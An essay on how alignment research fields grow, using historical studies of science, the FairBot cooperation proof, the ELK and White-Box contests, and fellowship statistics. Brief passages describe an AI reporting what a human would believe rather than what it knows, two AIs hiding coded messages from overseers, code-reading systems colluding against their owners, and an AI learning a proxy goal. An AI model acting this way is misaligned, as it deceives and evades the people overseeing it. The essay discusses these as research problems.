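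Once someone publishes an idea, it is also hard to tell who else was close to having it. After Einstein published his equations, nobody had reason to finish a rival version. Sociologists have tried to get round this by collecting cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of these, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton later analysed 264 cases, 179 of which had two discoverers and 51 of which had three. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that a genius makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken a large number of lesser scientists.

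The historian Derek de Solla Price showed that you would expect figures like Merton's if discovery were partly luck. Suppose each idea within reach attracts an average of μ independent discoverers before it becomes widely known. If they arrive at random, the chance that an idea has exactly k discoverers is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. The ratio of ideas with three discoverers to ideas with two should then be μ/3. In Merton's data it is 51/179, which makes μ about 0.85. Price used μ = 1, and the table shows what would happen if the number of researchers then doubled.

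| Independent discoverers | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% of ideas | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 59% |

In this model, 58 per cent of discovered ideas have a single discoverer, even though everyone is replaceable. The lack of a known rival is therefore only weak evidence that nobody else could have had the same idea. As with Scherer's darts, doubling the number of researchers helps less when the field already finds most of the ideas within its reach.

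The model assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find, but the most important ones are presumably harder. The lists also count discoveries as the same when they were only similar. In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, John Wentworth complained that the lists leave out the cases an ambitious researcher should study, the ones in which nobody else was close. But such cases are hard to verify unless other people ignored the discovery for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other biologists rediscovered them in 1900. So Mendel was replaceable, but only after 34 years, which would be too long for a field with a deadline.

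### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists can test more directly whether leaders are replaceable, by looking at what happens to a field after one of them dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used a computer to group papers by topic into narrow subfields, then compared the 3,076 subfields that belonged to the scientists who had died with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

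After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everybody else rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on different earlier research.

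Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 per cent for less cited stars. Outsiders also seemed less willing to enter subfields where everyone used the same ideas or worked with the same people, though that evidence is weaker. The stars hadn't been keeping them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that awarded government grants and only three had edited a journal.

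An earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 star scientists who had died. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent after the deaths and didn't recover. So a leader's own research programme seems to suffer when the leader dies, even if others advance the subject in a different direction.

Neither study shows what would have happened if the star had never had a founding idea. The average scientist in the 2019 study died at 61, probably long after having their most important ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Conceptual alignment is closer to mathematics than to the life sciences in this respect.

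The findings do weaken one of Soares's arguments. He quoted Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, which would mean waiting decades for each change of view. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. In their own data, the people who changed a subfield were mostly new to it, but not necessarily new to science. A field that can attract experienced people from elsewhere may therefore not have to wait for a new generation.

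## What happened when theoretical fields grew quickly

American physics grew faster after the Second World War than any other science. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) calculates that the number of new physics doctorates per year doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, compared with about every thirteen years before the war. By the mid-1950s, American universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

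### Teaching quantum mechanics to large classes

In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) used lecture notes, exams and textbooks to study how this growth changed the teaching of quantum mechanics. In the 1930s Robert Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. Nearly a fifth of his lecture notes covered conceptual puzzles, such as what it means for a theory to predict only probabilities. By the mid-1950s most first-year graduate courses had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100. Kaiser compared departments of different sizes and found that when a class was three times as large, the share of time spent on conceptual puzzles was about one-fifth as great.

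Lothar Nordheim, who taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950, spent two lectures on a single experiment that shows how strangely quantum particles behave. Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students at Cornell and told them he wouldn't follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy". American physicists published 33 textbooks for first-year graduate students between 1949 and 1979, and only about a tenth of the books' 6,261 problems asked students to discuss anything in words.

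One reason was that calculations are easier to mark. When Stanford's physics department admitted ten to twelve graduate students a year, its faculty kept detailed notes on each student's performance in the oral exam. As the number admitted rose towards 37, they stopped keeping these notes, replaced the essays in the written exam with calculations, and even considered true-or-false questions.

Enrolments collapsed in the early 1970s, and conceptual questions became more common again. Stanford admitted 16 students in 1972, and 40 per cent of the problems in its exam that year called for short answers or essays, nearly double the proportion in the previous decade. More than half the problems in one 1976 textbook were of this kind.

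This reversal suggests that class size mattered, but other things changed at the same time. Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), report that the armed forces had paid for 96 per cent of academic physics research in 1949, and they presumably wanted people who could calculate. Defence spending fell in the early 1970s along with enrolments. Nordheim is a counterexample to military influence, because he had worked on the atomic bomb and was about to work on the hydrogen bomb, yet still taught his small class about concepts. Other countries also fit the class-size pattern. Textbooks in Britain and the Soviet Union, where enrolments surged, had few discussion questions until numbers fell. Enrolments didn't surge in France, West Germany or Austria, and textbooks there kept their long chapters on interpretation. Kaiser's evidence is correlational, and the comparison of lecture notes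 covers only a few courses.

It's unclear whether the change was bad for physics. Kaiser argues that it wasn't a dumbing down, because postwar students solved problems that would have defeated leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. During the same decades, physicists built most of the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. But the change probably slowed progress on the meaning of quantum mechanics. In 1964 John Bell proved that experiments could distinguish quantum mechanics from a large class of more intuitive theories, and very few physicists took notice for several years.

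Physicists could make progress while neglecting interpretation because they already had equations that worked, but conceptual alignment researchers are still looking for an equivalent. If growth pushed them towards work that a busy supervisor can mark quickly, the field would lose the conceptual work it most needs.

### Competing for the same posts

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. American mathematics had very little money to spare, unlike the physics departments, which had money for their new students.

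Soviet and American mathematicians had developed different specialities during decades of near isolation. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used this difference as a natural experiment. They measured how closely the earlier work of each of about 29,000 American mathematicians matched the Soviet pattern, then compared how their output changed after 1992. If the main effect of the émigrés was to spread new ideas, the Americans whose work matched most closely should have gained the most.

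American mathematicians whose work most closely matched Soviet research lost the most output. Moving from no correlation with Soviet research to a perfect correlation reduced a mathematician's output by about 0.13 papers a year. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. This estimate compares two extremes, however, and among the ten most prolific Americans the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.63. The quarter of Americans whose work matched Soviet research most closely also wrote roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer papers that ended up among the most cited 5 or 10 per cent.

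The total number of papers hardly changed. Borjas and Doran predicted from earlier trends that the existing American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They actually published 8,875. The émigrés added 371, which brought the total to about 9,245. The gap between that total and the prediction is too small to count as a real difference.

A shortage of posts could produce this result even if every émigré was brilliant. Suppose a country has 100 research posts and each mathematician publishes two papers a year, for a total of 200. Ten immigrants who each publish three papers a year then take ten of the posts. The total rises to 210, but the original mathematicians' share falls to 180. If the country had created ten extra posts for the immigrants, the total would have been 230 and all the original mathematicians would have kept their posts.

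Limited space in journals has a similar effect. If the journals print 500 papers a year, they will turn down the 501st best, however good it is. Mathematicians could prove twice as many theorems without publishing any more papers, so a flat number of papers doesn't show that knowledge stopped growing.

Posts were scarce. Mathematics departments that train doctoral students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95, and in the strongest departments the number fell. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the émigrés settle in, and all of them refused. Young mathematicians suffered most. Those in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing altogether, as you would expect if they had lost the chance of a research job.

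Competition for jobs was only one cause of the losses. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived, and also where mathematicians published more in international journals. Someone could therefore lose out to a Soviet mathematician who had not emigrated.

The émigrés also brought benefits. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet mathematician, could help because Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Doctoral students supervised by émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work, although they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

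These losses differ from the duplicated effort that economists summarise with λ, because a mathematician who leaves for Wall Street hasn't duplicated anybody's work. A funder can avoid most of these losses by paying for new alignment posts, but could cause them by paying only for training.

### Too many papers to read

When a field produces more posts and papers, its researchers don't gain any time to read them. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, advised subscribers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. He feared that readers were so overwhelmed that they looked only at a few papers in their own narrow fields. In the mid-1950s, the society that published the journal refused to split it because influential members thought this would divide physics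 into compartments. By 1970 the journal was so large that the society split it into four.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a flood of papers can stop new ideas from spreading. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to well-known work. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, and none gets it for long enough to catch on.

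"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects, linked by 1.8 billion citations. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of the citations. When they published 100,000 a year, the top 0.1 per cent received 5.7 per cent. The most cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

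Chu and Evans also measured whether papers were "disruptive", meaning that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it was based on. If ten later papers cite it and seven of them don't cite its sources, it counts as disruptive. The table shows the share of papers that were disruptive. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published per year | Share that are disruptive | Number that are disruptive |
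|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 |

So the number of disruptive papers still rises as a field grows. A field a hundred times larger produces about 27 times as many, or about seven times as many if we count only papers that score in the top 5 per cent for disruption. The returns diminish steeply, but they aren't evidence that growth makes a field produce fewer new ideas. The new ideas may be harder to find among so many papers, which is what worries Chu and Evans.

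Older fields also tend to be larger, and may have settled on classic papers simply because they have had time to. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans accept that they can't directly rule this out. After they control for year and subject, making a field ten times larger raises the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would then raise it by 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the simpler comparison. Their best evidence that size matters is that individual electrical engineers, followed over time, became slightly more likely to cite the most famous papers as the field grew.

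Citations are also a poor record of where ideas come from. Researchers may cite a famous paper out of habit, or stop citing an idea because everybody has absorbed it. The disruption measure has a further problem with missing data. If a database lacks a paper's list of references, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so the paper looks completely disruptive. Older papers are more likely to have missing references, and in 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that this error explained much of a well-known finding that science had become less disruptive since 1945. That finding concerned change over time rather than the size of fields, but it relied on the same kind of measure.

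A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that new tools can still spread quickly through a large field if a small laboratory can check for itself that they work. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The post argues that theoretical ideas spread less easily because careers in large fields depend more on social dynamics than on insight. It offers no data for this, but it's plausible that people adopt an idea more readily when they can test it themselves.

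Conceptual alignment is probably too small for this kind of crowding to matter soon. If its hundred or so researchers each publish one or two papers a year, the field could grow fivefold and still be near the top row of the table. Its shortage of experienced readers is a more immediate problem, and citation data can't show how quickly the shortage would get worse.

### Everyone working on the same thing

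Theorists can crowd into one topic even when their field isn't growing. In December 2015, the teams running two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. The excess might have been the first sign of an unknown particle, and theorists wrote about 500 papers on it in eight months. In August 2016, both teams announced that the excess had disappeared as they collected more data.

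The particle physicist Mihailo Backović published a model of such bursts while this one was still going on. In the model, papers arrive at random, at an average rate that falls as people lose interest and run out of ideas. If interest falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the announcement, the total number of papers grows like the logarithm of t, so roughly as many appear between day 10 and day 100 as between day 100 and day 1,000. If interest falls exponentially, the total levels off. With only two adjustable numbers, the model fit nine bursts in particle physics. Backović forecast at most 310 papers on the 750 GeV signal by June 2016, which was probably too low, given how many there were by August.

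The curve might have looked the same if the particle had been real, so a good fit doesn't show that the papers were a waste of time. Most of the theorists probably lost a few weeks or months, and experiments soon showed that the particle wasn't real. If many conceptual alignment researchers worked from a mistaken definition of a goal, they would have no experiment to reveal the mistake.

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to bring gravity and the other forces into a single theory. Nobody has found a practical way to test it, and physicists have disagreed about whether it deserves so many researchers. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin argued that string theorists held so many American posts in fundamental theory that young people with other ideas struggled to find work. He blamed a system in which established theorists choose people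 who share their approach. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, replied that physicists worked on the subject because it had produced better results than its rivals, and that Smolin was treating a scientific judgement as a sociological one.

String theorists would hold most of the posts on either account, so their share of posts can't show which account is right. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders moved into a subfield after its star had died, which gives Smolin some indirect support, but they studied the life sciences. Even if Polchinski was right about the merits, a funder might want to support a few rivals in case string theory turns out to be wrong.

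### What numbers cause and what rewards cause

Some of the damage in these cases came from rules that people could have changed. In the early 1950s Berkeley's physics department dismissed a young theorist who worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory. Kaiser reports that the department head was satisfied with the theorist's research and teaching, and thought the topic might prove important. But the department had more than 200 graduate students who needed thesis topics, and this work didn't supply topics they could finish in a reasonable time. Berkeley had little choice about supervising the students it had admitted, but it could have judged the theorist by something other than how many easy projects his work generated.

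The government's reasons for expanding so fast were also weak. In the 1950s officials and journalists repeated the claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Kaiser traces this to a careful report whose figures supported the claim only by counting engineering, agriculture and health and leaving out science and mathematics. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one. Congress nevertheless responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 by paying for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, enough to increase the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70 per cent. By 1971 the profession's main job service had 1,053 registered physicists and 53 jobs.

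A surge like this harms people who train for posts that don't exist, and it can harm research too, if competition for posts leads people to choose safe topics. Both harms depend on funding and hiring as well as the number of researchers. Congress could have paid for fewer fellowships and more permanent posts, and universities could have reserved some posts for people with slow or unpopular projects. Chu and Evans similarly recommend that universities reward fewer, deeper papers.

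The limit on experienced people's time is harder to change, because money can't produce ten years of experience in one year, so the pace of growth matters. If a field of 100 people doubles every year and nobody leaves, it has 800 members after three years, and each original member has seven newcomers to advise. If it doubles every five years instead, it has about 152 members after three years, with about one newcomer for every two original members. The slower field takes fifteen years to reach 800, which may be too late if superintelligence arrives within the next few years.

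## Turning alignment questions into problems that outsiders can solve

Outsiders can help with a precisely stated problem, but someone first has to turn a vague question into one whose answer people can prove or check. Agent foundations has at least one clear success of this kind, and it is short enough to follow in full.

### Two programs that read each other

The vague question was whether AI systems that can inspect each other's code could trust each other. Researchers made it precise with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play only once and can't see into each other's minds, the standard advice is to defect.

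Now suppose the players are programs, and each reads the other's source code before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so a single extra space in one of two CliqueBots makes both defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one.

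Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. This is surprising because each seems to need the other to choose first, so you might expect both searches to fail.

The proof needs a little notation. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If φ is a sentence, PA ⊢ φ means that a proof of φ from those axioms exists. Mathematicians can code each proof as a number, which lets PA describe its own proofs. The sentence □φ, written in the language of arithmetic, means "some number codes a proof of φ". The arrow in □φ → φ means "if the first, then the second". Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, is this:

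If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

According to the theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can already prove. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ means only that φ is true if PA can prove it. The argument about FairBot then takes four steps.

1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose PA has a proof of φ. Each FairBot will eventually find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate itself, which makes φ true.
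3. Step 2 relies only on how the two programs work, so PA can carry out the same reasoning. That gives PA ⊢ (□φ → φ).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ. The proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as an extra axiom. The larger system can prove that PA has no proof of φ. That amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" could only cause a contradiction if PA proved φ. By Gödel's result, the larger system is therefore inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts PA, and PA proves φ.

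FairBot is also hard to exploit. As long as PA proves only true things about what the programs do, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to argue that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by switching to a different program.

Stating the question this way quickly led to others. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would score more by defecting, so Barász and colleagues looked for a program without this weakness. Barász's five coauthors included Christiano and Yudkowsky, two of the leaders Soares later named as examples of researchers whose work did not speed up each other's. One joint paper is weak evidence against Soares, but it suggests that people with different research directions can work together once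 a problem is stated precisely.

Real programs can't search forever, so Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies a version that checks only proofs of length k or less. If k is tiny, the programs can't finish any proof, so both defect. They cooperate once k is large enough, but how large it has to be is an open problem. The general problem is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of a sentence P can require, given a k-symbol proof of □P → P. Levine would like an upper limit that grows no faster than some fixed power of k and the length of P, with actual numbers in it, so that a programmer could work out how long a search to allow.

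### How relevance gets lost

The theorem assumes that you can prove things about a program by reading it. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numerical weights that even its developers mostly can't interpret, so a rival that read them would have little basis for a proof. The theorem also assumes that each program sees the code its opponent will really run, but a company could publish one model and deploy another.

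The game's rules also define in advance what counts as cooperating. When two AI agents negotiate a supply contract for their owners, much of the difficulty is saying which deals would be cooperative. People also may not want the agents to cooperate at all. Levine warns that systems able to read each other could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people couldn't detect. Someone could therefore find the exact value of k without knowing whether two real systems would cooperate or whether people should want them to.

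Researchers have tried to put some of this back. One alternative to FairBot runs its opponent's code and responds to what it does, but has a small chance of acting without running the code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Logical induction gives an agent something like probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could then be 90 per cent confident that an unfamiliar program will cooperate. Each of these improvements covers one gap and had to be formulated separately.

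A second problem in Levine's survey simplifies a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, they found that the AI had learned to go right. The worry is that a powerful AI might learn a similar stand-in for the goal its developers intended. Levine reduces the game to a single line, puts the coin away from the right-hand end in a small fraction of the training runs, and asks for the probability that a two-layer network learns "move right". When Levine published the survey in September 2026, nobody had an answer even for a network two units wide.

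A mathematician could start on that problem immediately, but someone who has just picked it from a list is badly placed to judge how much the answer would reveal about a system with a trillion weights.

### Inviting outsiders in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was pitching alignment to mathematicians by about 2012 to 2014. People there liked to say that alignment was more of a maths problem than a programming problem, according to a participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum in July 2026. The Institute tried to divide the problem into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy, then mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. People could work on these pieces without registering, so it's hard to count how many did. The same participant still wanted to know whether the effort had won over anyone who would otherwise have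 lost interest, or had produced anything obviously useful.

Other attempts differed mainly in how much of the problem the organisers formulated first. In 2014 a LessWrong user launched a *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, with no prize money. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed the model in 2009 as a way to decide how to act when you aren't sure which moral theory is right. If you have 60 per cent confidence in one theory and 40 per cent in another, you imagine a parliament with 60 delegates for the first and 40 for the second, and do what it would decide.

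Bostrom and Ord hadn't specified how the delegates would bargain or vote. A commenter on the post thought LessWrong had the right kind of community for a Polymath project. The successful Polymath projects had a clear target from the start, but here the participants had to choose the rules before they could prove anything about them. One suggested starting from standard bargaining theory, but immediately found that they would still have to decide how to express each theory's preferences as numbers and what happens if the delegates can't agree. Somebody who later searched for papers developing the idea was surprised to find none. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, an Oxford working paper, eventually settled on a rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

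Between 2017 and 2019, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano ran a prize for alignment work on any topic. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports that the first round attracted more than 40 entries in two months and that six winners received a total of $15,000, three times the planned amount. The next three rounds attracted 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers thought the prize lacked prestige and took up too much of their time. One person who had followed it suggested that about 30 people had entered once and then been discouraged by how polished the winning entries were.

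### A contest judged by argument

The Alignment Research Center prepared its contest much more thoroughly. The subject was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows. For example, an AI might guard a diamond in a vault and predict what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. Training it to say so is hard because the trainers can only reward answers that look right to them. An AI that has learned to say what a person watching the video would believe gets the same reward as an honest one.

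Formulating the problem took a lot of work. The Center had spent about nine months on ELK by the time it announced the contest results. A co-author from outside the Center logged about 100 hours helping with its report on the problem, mainly by making it easier for outsiders to read.

The Alignment Research Center's rules, set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, made the research into a kind of game. An entrant proposed a training method, and the judges tried to describe a situation in which it would fail. For example, several people suggested rewarding the AI if its answers change when the diamond disappears but the picture stays the same, but an AI could get that reward by varying its answers at random. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it, and up to $50,000 if it was promising and contained an idea they hadn't considered.

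The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the contest received 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January 2022 and awarded $70,000. The total had reached 197 proposals when the contest closed a month later. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether. No proposal won a $50,000 prize or solved the problem.

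Some of the 197 entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches the Center had already considered. About half the prizes went to versions of one idea, which was to reward the AI for giving answers that a second AI finds useful. The judges objected that the two AIs could pass information in code, hidden in answers that no human could check. Because the entries overlapped so much, they were worth far less than the same number of independent attempts.

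*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* notes that the Center had only two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. The Center didn't say how many hours the judging took, but at an hour per proposal, the reading alone would have taken one of them about five weeks of full-time work. They admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to go back and correct mistakes. In the comments under the results, one judge argued with an entrant over several long messages before realising that they were discussing two different proposals. The judge then agreed that the entrant's idea was more promising than some of the others, and sketched a new objection to it.

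Entering took little time by comparison. Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board, spent about 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but felt he had achieved his goal of understanding the problem well enough to criticise the report. The Center ran the contest mainly to find people to hire, so it may have been worth the judges' time even though it produced no solution.

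### A contest judged by computer

Four years later, the Center's work on predicting the rare behaviour of neural networks had produced a problem that a computer could mark. In its 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, contestants receive the weights of a network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer over random inputs. They have a fixed amount of computing power and try to be more accurate than they would be by using it to run the network on samples. AIcrowd, which hosts the competition, scores each entry by its average squared error, with a bonus for using less computing power.

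The prizes come to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). A computer ranks the entrants for most of this money, but experts still have to read some entries. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, its staff award $30,000 to the entries that most improve their understanding.

The drawback of automatic scoring is that the networks are random. They are untrained, so they have no goals and no knowledge to hide. The Center is betting that it can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training. Some contestants asked for trained networks, but the organisers worried that people would spend heavily on computing beforehand to fit a predictor to the answers instead of analysing the networks. In the warm-up round, most of the best entries seem to have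 been variants of an algorithm the Center had already published, combined with small networks that learned to correct its estimates. The organisers then made the contest networks four times deeper, hoping to force contestants to go beyond that algorithm.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, pays researchers to work on broad topics in the language of their own fields. *Learning Theory*, one of AISI's research agendas, covers how the training process shapes what a system does in new situations. Another agenda, on computational complexity, suggests that formalising some intuitive ideas about AI security might make them manageable, much as the concept of entropy did for information theory. Applicants therefore have to formulate part of the problem themselves, which should suit a complexity theorist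 with years available better than a student with a free weekend. AISI also has to judge whether applicants can do the work before they have done it.

### Two hundred pages in one night

Lists of open problems are another way to reach outsiders. In July 2025, Kumar asked researchers for questions to present at a conference on alignment theory, and had already received some from the Alignment Research Center (*contributing to an open problems list*, 2025). Levine's project is larger, with eight open problems in the survey and many more in a public repository.

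AI systems wrote most of the repository's first problems. Levine describes leaving Anthropic's model Claude Fable to work overnight in July 2026 and waking to about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check whether each was really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the start of the list.

That check produced the clearest result so far. While examining the question about FairBot's search length, the OpenAI model found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers produced a machine-checked proof of one version of the theorem. The search-length question was still open in September.

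If a machine can write 200 pages of problems in a night, precise problems are no longer scarce. It's harder to know which ones matter, and an AI model's judgment that a problem is plausibly relevant is weak evidence that it does. The eight problems in the survey also leave most of the conceptual work undone. Seven require a proof, a number or a method for something already defined. Only one, about how networks learn in stages, requires the solver to find the right definition first.

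### Can anyone state the important parts?

The academic mathematician who started the July 2026 thread saw a rare chance to recruit. Colleagues were watching AI systems prove theorems that would once have made a career, and some were leaving for AI companies without having thought about the dangers. The mathematician had persuaded about 20 people that the risk of catastrophe was above 5 per cent. Colleagues had been incredulous a year earlier, but now they also asked what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer. Levine announced the repository in the same thread, and others recommended the Alignment Research Center and Kosoy's agenda as places that could use mathematical talent.

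One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that there was much to hand over to outsiders, because many of the problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". Proofs about programs, which agent foundations has relied on since the beginning, illustrate the second difficulty. Programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove very little about them in general, and make progress only by finding special cases with more structure, such as FairBot.

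The participant's example of an ill-defined problem was the "counterlogical", a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that can prove what it's going to do needs something like this to consider doing anything else. But there is no situation in which the false statement is true, so mathematicians have nothing to describe. Someone first has to decide by philosophical argument what properties a sensible answer should have. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed with the whole assessment.

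Someone who had left the field a couple of years earlier gave a more pessimistic reply. They saw alignment as more of a philosophical problem than a mathematical one, and thought it wasn't feasible to direct people to the parts that matter. Those parts require somebody to think about an unanswered question for years and keep revising the basic concepts, as Grothendieck and Scholze did in mathematics, and few newcomers seem inclined to work that way. They guessed that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades still wouldn't come close to a solution, but conceded that this view might be deluded.

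FairBot is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the question behind it was also once vague. But two of the field's leaders were among the people who made it precise. Insiders also formulated the problem for the ELK contest, and outsiders mostly rediscovered ideas the insiders already had. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal to translate alignment theory into machine-checkable form, says the field is held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of people to work on them. This admission is somewhat more credible because the proposal would appeal more to funders if the opposite were true.

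Another objection in the thread was that recruitment lowers the field's average judgement, because the people who worried about AI earliest had to notice the problem for themselves and later recruits did not. A mathematician who cares mainly about puzzles might pick one whose solution helps companies build more powerful systems. The person who started the thread replied that institutions often work well when a few people with good judgement set the direction and a larger group with technical skill follows it. That may be so, but the field would still depend on those few people to choose its problems.

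The best reason to keep posing problems may be that some solvers go on to pose their own, which adds far more to the field than solving an existing one. Jacob Hilton won money in the first round of the ELK contest in 2022, and by 2026 was working at the Alignment Research Center and helping to organise its new challenge. Hilton might have joined without the contest, and one career doesn't establish a pattern.

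## Training people to choose their own research directions

Most newcomers to alignment start by applying for a fellowship of one to three months, usually under an experienced researcher, rather than by leading a research direction. They then look for a job or a grant. Conceptual research can lose them at any of these stages.

### Getting a place

MATS, the largest fellowship, matches fellows with mentors in Berkeley and London for ten to twelve weeks. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an analysis of MATS's records, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants could tick several tracks, and 36 of the 687 who ticked theory received offers. Some of those 36 may have joined an empirical project, so theory accounted for at most 29 per cent of offers.

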